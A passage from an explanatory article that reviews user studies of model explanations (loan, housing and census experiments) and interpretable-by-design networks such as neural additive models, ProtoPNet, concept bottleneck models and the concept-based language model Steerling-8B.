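Bell and colleagues then asked people to name the model's most important feature, which the overview had already stated. In the school survey, 96 percent answered correctly with the random forest and SHAP, 94 percent with the linear regression, 87 percent with the plain random forest and 78 percent with the decision tree. People who saw a tree tended to choose the feature at its root or at the end of a branch. McTavish and colleagues showed that the order of the tests in a tree can be partly arbitrary, so its layout can mislead people about which feature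 matters most.

John-Mathews asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter received no explanation. Another quarter saw a points table, the kind of scoring system that Rudin recommends. It gave the application 201 points, and approval required more than 210. Participants could see from the table that shortening the loan to 8 months would add 10 points, enough for approval. A neural network about as accurate as the points table made the decision for the remaining two groups. One group saw a chart of Shapley values, and the other saw two counterfactuals, one about the size of the loan and one about its length.

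Everyone then answered two questions of each type. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Question | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this feature help or hurt the application? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How could you improve your chances? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen to a different application? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

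These scores largely reflect what each explanation contained. The Shapley chart had green bars for features that helped and red bars for features that hurt, so people could read the answers to the first pair of questions directly from it. It did not cover other values of those features. The points table listed the points for every value, so people could look up any change. That is an advantage of a readable model, and it would help an actual applicant too.

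However, people who read the counterfactuals got only about half of the answers right on the two questions about improving one's chances, even though the counterfactuals contained both answers. One answer may have been hard to believe, because asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 improved the chances of approval.

The counterfactuals also seem to have made people worse at predicting the result of a different application, such as one from somebody with life insurance instead of a car. John-Mathews suggests the counterfactuals drew attention away from the features they left out. The results are preliminary and concern a single refusal, so they do not show how people would do with other loans or other kinds of decision.

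### Noticing the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a model's weights corrected its overestimate of an apartment's price less than people who did not. The apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its prediction by $700,000. People who had a model, whether or not they saw its weights, also gave higher estimates than people who had no model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, produced the same result.

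In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing them the weights no longer did any harm. The researchers suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning half of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning led people to correct the model more. Seeing the weights made no significant difference to those who were warned, but it again made the others worse at correcting the price.

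A warning also made one kind of post-hoc explanation more effective in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. Warnings are easy to add, and software could show one automatically whenever a case looks unlike the training data.

One detail of the apartment experiments favors Rudin. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the problem with bathrooms by reading their model's weights, then invented an apartment to exploit it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The same formula therefore helped experts looking for faults in the model but hindered laypeople judging individual apartments.

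Experts miss faults too. Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine census data and a model that predicts who has a high income. Six used a GAM and five used SHAP with boosted trees. The researchers had built in six common problems. For one, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions jump at 38. A plotted curve should reveal such a jump, but only four of the 11 questioned it. One GAM user was unsure why it was there but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems.

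The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, again split between the GAM and SHAP. GAM users answered more questions about the charts correctly and found the work less demanding. For about half the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, and the GAM users among them were more skeptical than the SHAP users.

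This is good evidence that the GAM's charts were easier to read than SHAP's. But it comes from a single pair of programs, so some of the difference may come from how their designers drew the charts. Several of the researchers, including Nori and Caruana, also helped develop the GAM software.

Reading the charts better did not lead to better decisions about the model. Few people in any group mentioned being suspicious of the data, the model or the charts. About two-thirds of participants rated the model as highly ready to deploy, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the GAM and SHAP, or between the real and the rearranged charts.

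### Relying on the model

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people would have done better, on average, to accept every prediction for ordinary apartments. They adjusted the predictions anyway, and those who saw the two-feature formula did so about as much as those who had the eight-feature black box.

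This measure has a weakness, because a person whose estimate ends up close to the model's may have started there. The third experiment therefore also measured the weight of advice, which is

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. People did not give significantly more weight to the simple visible formula than to the eight-feature black box. Labeling the black box's predictions as those of a human expert made no significant difference either.

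Post-hoc explanations have improved decisions in some tasks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two experiments in which people inspected images with help from an AI system, with or without explanatory heatmaps. Radiologists performed better with the heatmaps in a study of 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays for lung lesions. In a factory inspection task, the heatmaps cut the median error rate to about a fifth of what it was without them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a result of this kind in their defense of post-hoc explanation.

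Shapley values did not have this effect in a recent trial. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, had 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, review 3,735 cases involving fraud, credit, income and maternal health (*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 2026). Reviewers always saw the model's risk score. For some cases, they also saw the four features with the largest Shapley values, which the researchers calculated in one of eight ways.

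None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy or reliably saved time. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, depending on the version. These estimates are imprecise, and for the version with the highest ratio, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit.

The two results may differ because the experts could do different things with the explanations. A radiologist can look at a highlighted spot and judge whether it is a lesion. A fraud analyst who learns that a customer's age raised the score still has to decide whether the customer is committing fraud. No experiment here directly tests whether this accounts for the difference, and neither the heatmap study nor the fraud trial shows whether people would have done even better with a model they could read.

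Bell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues as evidence that explanation tools can also make their users worse at some tasks when organizations adopt them without testing.

### Feeling confident

In the fraud trial, three of the eight versions of Shapley values clearly raised reviewers' confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.49 to 1.58. If reviewers had strong confidence in half of their decisions without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 1.58 would raise that share to about 61 percent. One of the three versions used the conditional value function, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use.

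Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Their concern is reasonable, since confidence rose without a measurable gain in accuracy. But accuracy did not measurably fall either, so the trial does not show that reviewers accepted more wrong scores.

The version that reviewers most often called clear, which treats the missing features as independent, did not significantly raise their confidence. Standard tests of faithfulness did not show which explanations people would find clear, so a company that chooses its explanation method by those tests would still have to check whether its staff understand the results.

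In the French loan study, people's confidence did not always match their ability. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they knew how to change their application to get the loan. Shapley values raised the average rating from 3.97 to 4.46, but people who saw them did hardly any better on questions that tested this knowledge. Counterfactuals made people more confident that they could predict the result of another application, but they did worse at predicting it. The points table raised both confidence and the number of correct answers.

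In both of Bell and colleagues' surveys, participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing than the black boxes. Those in the housing survey also felt they understood the interpretable models less. The paper's discussion reports no difference on any of its four measures, but its statistical tables contradict this.

The studies may conflict because they presented models in different forms. John-Mathews gave people a table with the applicant's points already added up, whereas Bell and colleagues gave them a tree diagram or a formula to apply themselves. In the school survey, people who reported confusion were worse at anticipating predictions, except with the plain random forest, where they had the least to read. That fits the idea that too much information overwhelms people, though those who struggled with the task may have been more likely to call the model confusing.

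Professional experience did not prevent false confidence. The 11 data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. In the larger survey, only 5.6 percent of participants could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and about half did not understand them at all. Some trusted the software because other people used it. One SHAP user reasoned that a "publicly available tool... must be doing something right". Others expected the tools to check automatically for social bias, which neither program does.

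The data scientists who read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model, as were those with longer experience in machine learning. A vendor that judges an explanation tool by how readily customers accept the model could therefore favor tools that customers misunderstand.

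## Deep networks built to explain themselves

For images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself, Rudin favors deep networks that learn their own features but compute the final answer from parts people can understand. This design keeps the learned features that make deep networks accurate and lets users follow the last step of a prediction without a separate explanation method.

### A small network for each feature

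The simplest hybrid is the neural additive model, a GAM in which a separate small neural network turns each feature's value into one number. Developers train the networks together. Their weights are as hard to follow as those of any other network, but each network has only one input, so a plot of its output shows exactly what it does with that feature.

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) found that these models were more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing GAMs. Neural additive models are more flexible than GAMs made of boosted trees because developers can train one model to predict several outcomes at once, as Agarwal and colleagues did with COMPAS data, or use it as a component of a more complex model.

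An additive model built from neural networks still has the limits of an additive form. In the loan-risk example, each feature has only two values, so each curve has only two points. The best neural additive model is therefore the same as the best linear surrogate and is off by one point for every applicant.

### Comparing parts of pictures

For images, the readable parts have to be larger than pixels. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed a network called ProtoPNet that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures, much as a birdwatcher might. It works in four steps:

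1. A standard image network turns the picture, which is 224 pixels wide and high, into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing that part of the picture.
2. The program compares every cell with a set of prototypes, which are lists of numbers of the same length. The smaller the distance between a cell and a prototype, the more similar they are.
3. For each prototype, the program keeps the score of the most similar cell.
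4. It multiplies these scores by weights, adds them up for each class, and converts the totals into probabilities.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest cell from a training picture of the same class, so there is always a real patch to show the user. In an example from the 2021 survey by Rudin and colleagues, the network identifies a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of clay-colored sparrows in the training pictures. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes how the program can also enlarge the grid of similarity scores and lay it over the picture as a heatmap. The training pictures need to be labeled only with the species, not with parts such as heads or wings.

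The last step is simple arithmetic. Suppose a picture scores 3 for the sparrow's head and 2 for its wing bars, and both weights are 1, so the sparrow's total is 5. If the closest rival species has a total of 4, the user can see that without the score for the wing bars, the network would have chosen the rival.

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes. When they combined several ProtoPNets, the result was as accurate as some of the best deep networks of the time, but users then had several sets of comparisons to read.

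Another design, BagNet, scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the scores. According to Grote, it came close to the best networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. This is a better result than Enouen and Liu got with an additive model on pictures of birds. A map of BagNet's patch scores is also faithful, because the scores are the terms of the sum, but it does not show why a patch received its score.

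### A network for mammograms

Grote's main example of a hybrid is a network that Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, built in 2021 to help doctors decide whether a breast lesion needs a biopsy. Radiologists marked the margins of the lesions in some of the training images, and training penalized the network for relying on other parts of the image. For a new lesion, the network highlights the region it used, compares it with typical margins from earlier cases and estimates the probability of cancer. The earlier cases at least suggest how to interpret the region, whereas Grote complains that saliency maps show doctors "where to look but not what to see".

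The radiologists in the study had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.91, and the network had roughly 0.84. The curve plots the share of cancers caught against the share of harmless lesions flagged, for every probability threshold a doctor could use to flag a lesion as cancer. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless lesions. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

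This is the same measure as the AUC in comparisons of GAMs. Across all pairings of a cancer with a harmless lesion, the radiologists put about 9 percent in the wrong order and the network about 16 percent. By this count the network made nearly twice as many errors as the radiologists, though Grote describes its performance as close to theirs.

Grote finds it unclear how the mammography network would compare with an unconstrained one, which is the comparison that matters most for the debate. Some researchers report deep networks that beat the average radiologist, though critics say many such studies selected patients in a biased way. Grote also wants evidence that doctors make fewer mistakes with the mammography network than with existing post-hoc methods. He would still accept a somewhat lower benchmark score for a model that performs steadily at different hospitals. That preference is sensible,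 but only tests at other hospitals would show whether the mammography network is steadier.

### Predicting concepts first

Prototypes give examples without naming what the examples have in common. A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead. One part predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part computes the answer from those concepts alone.

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on knee X-rays, using 36,369 data points from a study of arthritis. Their model first estimated ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then used them to grade the severity of the disease. On both this task and bird identification, the design's accuracy was competitive with that of standard networks.

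The main drawback is that the training data must include labels for the correct concepts as well as the correct answer. Koh and colleagues reduced this work for their bird pictures by giving every bird of a species the same concept labels. Such a label can be wrong for a particular picture, for example if a branch hides the bird's wing.

The advantage is that users can correct the model. Suppose a lender's network reads bank statements, predicts whether the applicant has a late payment and high debt, and then applies the loan-risk formula. For one applicant it predicts both, which gives a score of 9. A loan officer checks the statement and finds the payment arrived on time. The officer changes the late-payment value from 1 to 0, which lowers the score to 3. The officer does not need to retrain the network or know how it misread the statement. Crossing out a feature on a SHAP chart would not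 change the decision.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the effect of such corrections. In this design, the bottleneck is a written caption, and a text classifier identifies the picture from the caption alone. The researchers took the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong in each dataset and added one concept typical of the correct class to every caption. Accuracy on these pictures rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, and for flowers it rose from 60.6 to 72.8 percent. The answers depend on the concepts, but the test overstates how much a user could help, because the researchers needed the correct answer to choose the concept.

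Developers can also convert a network they have already trained. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as the "post-hoc concept bottleneck". The developers leave every layer but the last unchanged and use a small set of labeled examples to find a direction in the network's internal activity for each concept. They then measure how far each input lies along these directions and train a sparse linear model on the measurements to replace the last layer.

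This saves a lot of labeling, but a network that never trained on the concepts may not represent them well. Koh and colleagues found that their bottleneck models predicted concepts with less error than linear classifiers applied to a standard network. Developers can recover lost accuracy by adding back some of the original network's output, but then part of the answer bypasses the concepts.

### Parts that do not mean what they seem to

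In every hybrid for images, people can read the final step but not the network that produces the parts. A part may therefore mean something different from what its name or picture suggests.

With concepts, this problem is called leakage, and Mahinpei and colleagues described it in 2021. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Similarly, the lender's network might give a value of 0.95 to applicants from one neighborhood who have late payments, and 0.85 to those from another. A loan officer would read both as "late payment". But for applicants with high debt, the formula turns these values into scores of 8.7 and 8.1, so the neighborhood affects the score without appearing among the concepts.

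Training both parts of the model together encourages leakage whenever the hidden information helps predict the answer. Leakage makes corrections harder to interpret. If the officer sets the late-payment value to exactly 1, the score changes partly because the correction has erased the information about the neighborhood.

One remedy is to train the two parts separately, so that the second learns only from the true concepts. The lender could also round every concept to 0 or 1, which would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 but hide cases in which the network's prediction was uncertain.

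Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar problem with ProtoPNet in 2021. The network compares image patches as lists of numbers, and two patches with similar lists may not look alike to a person. Even the small distortions from JPEG compression could disrupt the matching. "This looks like that" can therefore be false of the pictures even though the network calculated the similarity correctly.

When two patches look alike, the user still cannot tell whether the network matched their color, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a separate method that changes one of these properties at a time and measures the effect on the similarity score. The method explains the network post hoc, although the network's designers meant to make such explanations unnecessary.

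Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, add that prototypes are often repetitive, so a user may learn little more from a list of them than from one. They try to find more distinct parts by grouping features from large pretrained vision models.

ProtoPNet's heatmaps also need checking. The layers of an image network mix information from neighboring areas, so the numbers in a cell can depend on pixels well outside the matching patch. A heatmap that highlights the head therefore does not prove that the network used only the head.

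Hybrids can also learn shortcuts. If all the X-rays with bone spurs came from one hospital, a network could predict "bone spurs" from that hospital's tag. The second part of the model would still look reasonable to a doctor. To find the fault, developers would need the same tools they use on black boxes, such as saliency maps or edited images.

The hybrid does make errors easier to find, because a doctor can look at the X-ray and check whether the bone spurs are there. With an ordinary network, the doctor sees only a grade for the whole knee and has to guess which observation went wrong.

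### Built in or placed on top

Grote distinguishes two kinds of interpretability by design. The strong kind uses simple models such as regressions and decision trees. The moderate kind, which he prefers for medicine, combines deep learning with readable components, as ProtoPNet and the mammography network do. He leaves open a difficult question raised by the moderate kind, which is whether building an attention map into the last layers of a network, rather than placing one on top, makes any difference to an explanation's faithfulness.

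If a network's prediction has to pass through the map of highlighted image regions, changing the map changes the prediction, and a user can check the calculation that leads from one to the other. If the map is only added on top, deleting it leaves the prediction unchanged. However, the layers below the map are equally hard to interpret in both networks, so building the map in does not show that the highlighted region contains a tumor.

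When developers add a component matters less than whether the model uses it to compute its answers. In a converted concept bottleneck, developers add the concepts after training, but the new model computes its answers from them.

### Language models with concepts inside

Since a decision tree cannot replace a large language model, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes using the language model without letting it make the decision. In a scenario about welfare benefits, the language model reads an application and extracts facts such as income and employment status. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, then works out whether the applicant is eligible. Experts design the diagram in advance, and an applicant could challenge any link in it. If the extracted facts conflict, the system prompts the language model to look again.

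This proposal is much like a concept bottleneck and has the same weakness, since a language model that misreads the applicant's income can still cause a wrong decision. Leonelli acknowledges that translating text into the diagram's variables remains unsolved. The proposal also suits only decisions whose variables experts can list beforehand.

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs instead put concepts inside the language model. Julius Adebayo, who led the sanity checks on saliency maps, supervised the project. The team argues that post-hoc methods look for a structure that ordinary training never created. A simple classifier can show that a network's internal activity contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. Sparse autoencoders can find different features when retrained from a different random start. SHAP may replace words with blanks that never appeared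 in the model's training data. A model's written reasoning may not match its computation. Even a faithful explanation describes only one of many equally good models that training could have produced.

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. To label its training text, its developers had another language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the 14 million different tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained a smaller program to apply these concepts to all the text. In a blind test on 34 of the concepts, people rated how well each name fit the words most associated with the concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people 3.50.

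At each position in a text, a language model produces a list of numbers, h. Its last layer uses h to give a score to every possible token, which is a word or part of a word. Steerling divides h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the 101,196 unnamed concepts without labels. By the end of training, it uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position. Because the last layer is linear, each token's score is the sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Suppose the token "goal" gets 2 points from the concept "sports", 1.5 from other concepts and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 4. Removing the contribution of "sports" would lower the score to 2.

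Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling learns to fill in hidden ones. Its training inputs therefore contain blanks, which makes a blank a better baseline for measuring how much a word in the prompt matters.

### What the concepts cost

Steerling was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The table compares its average benchmark scores, in percent, with those of models of similar size. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

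| Model | Before instruction tuning (seven benchmarks) | After instruction tuning (six benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling is about 10 percent below the average of the other five models before instruction tuning and about 26 percent below it afterwards. All of these models are far weaker than today's best.

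The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the table does not show how much of the gap comes from the concepts. For a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale, and that the concepts become easier to interpret as models get larger. But the largest models without the layer used less than a seven-hundredth of Steerling's computing power, so their estimate of the loss at full size is an extrapolation.

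### Does Steerling escape the criticisms of post-hoc methods?

Some of the team's criticisms also apply to Steerling. Its three parts always add up exactly to h, even if the concepts describe h badly, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. An analyst could get an equally exact sum for an ordinary language model by adding a sparse autoencoder's error to its features.

Before instruction tuning, the concepts account for about 88 percent of the scores by the team's measure. This includes the unnamed concepts, so the share that people can read may be much smaller. The team decided to keep the remainder. Removing it from a smaller test model lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from about 36 to 31 percent, where guessing would give 25.

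The team measures the influence of each word in the prompt with Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that did little better than guessing in most of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests. Steerling was trained on blanks, which the method uses as its starting point, but not on the mixtures of a blank and a word that the method also averages over.

Users can try to control the model by strengthening or weakening a concept. But after the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts in a test never became active when the researchers tried to strengthen them, so the team had to add a training phase that taught the model to respond.

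The concept layer also explains only the last step. It can show that "sports" raised the score of "goal", but not how the 32 layers before it produced "sports". Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. Even with a fixed list of concepts, two training runs could lead the model to use different ones, giving different explanations of the same sentence.

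Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept the team's own standard that an explanation should predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input. Researchers can apply this test to features identified only after training, as Anthropic did when it suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5.
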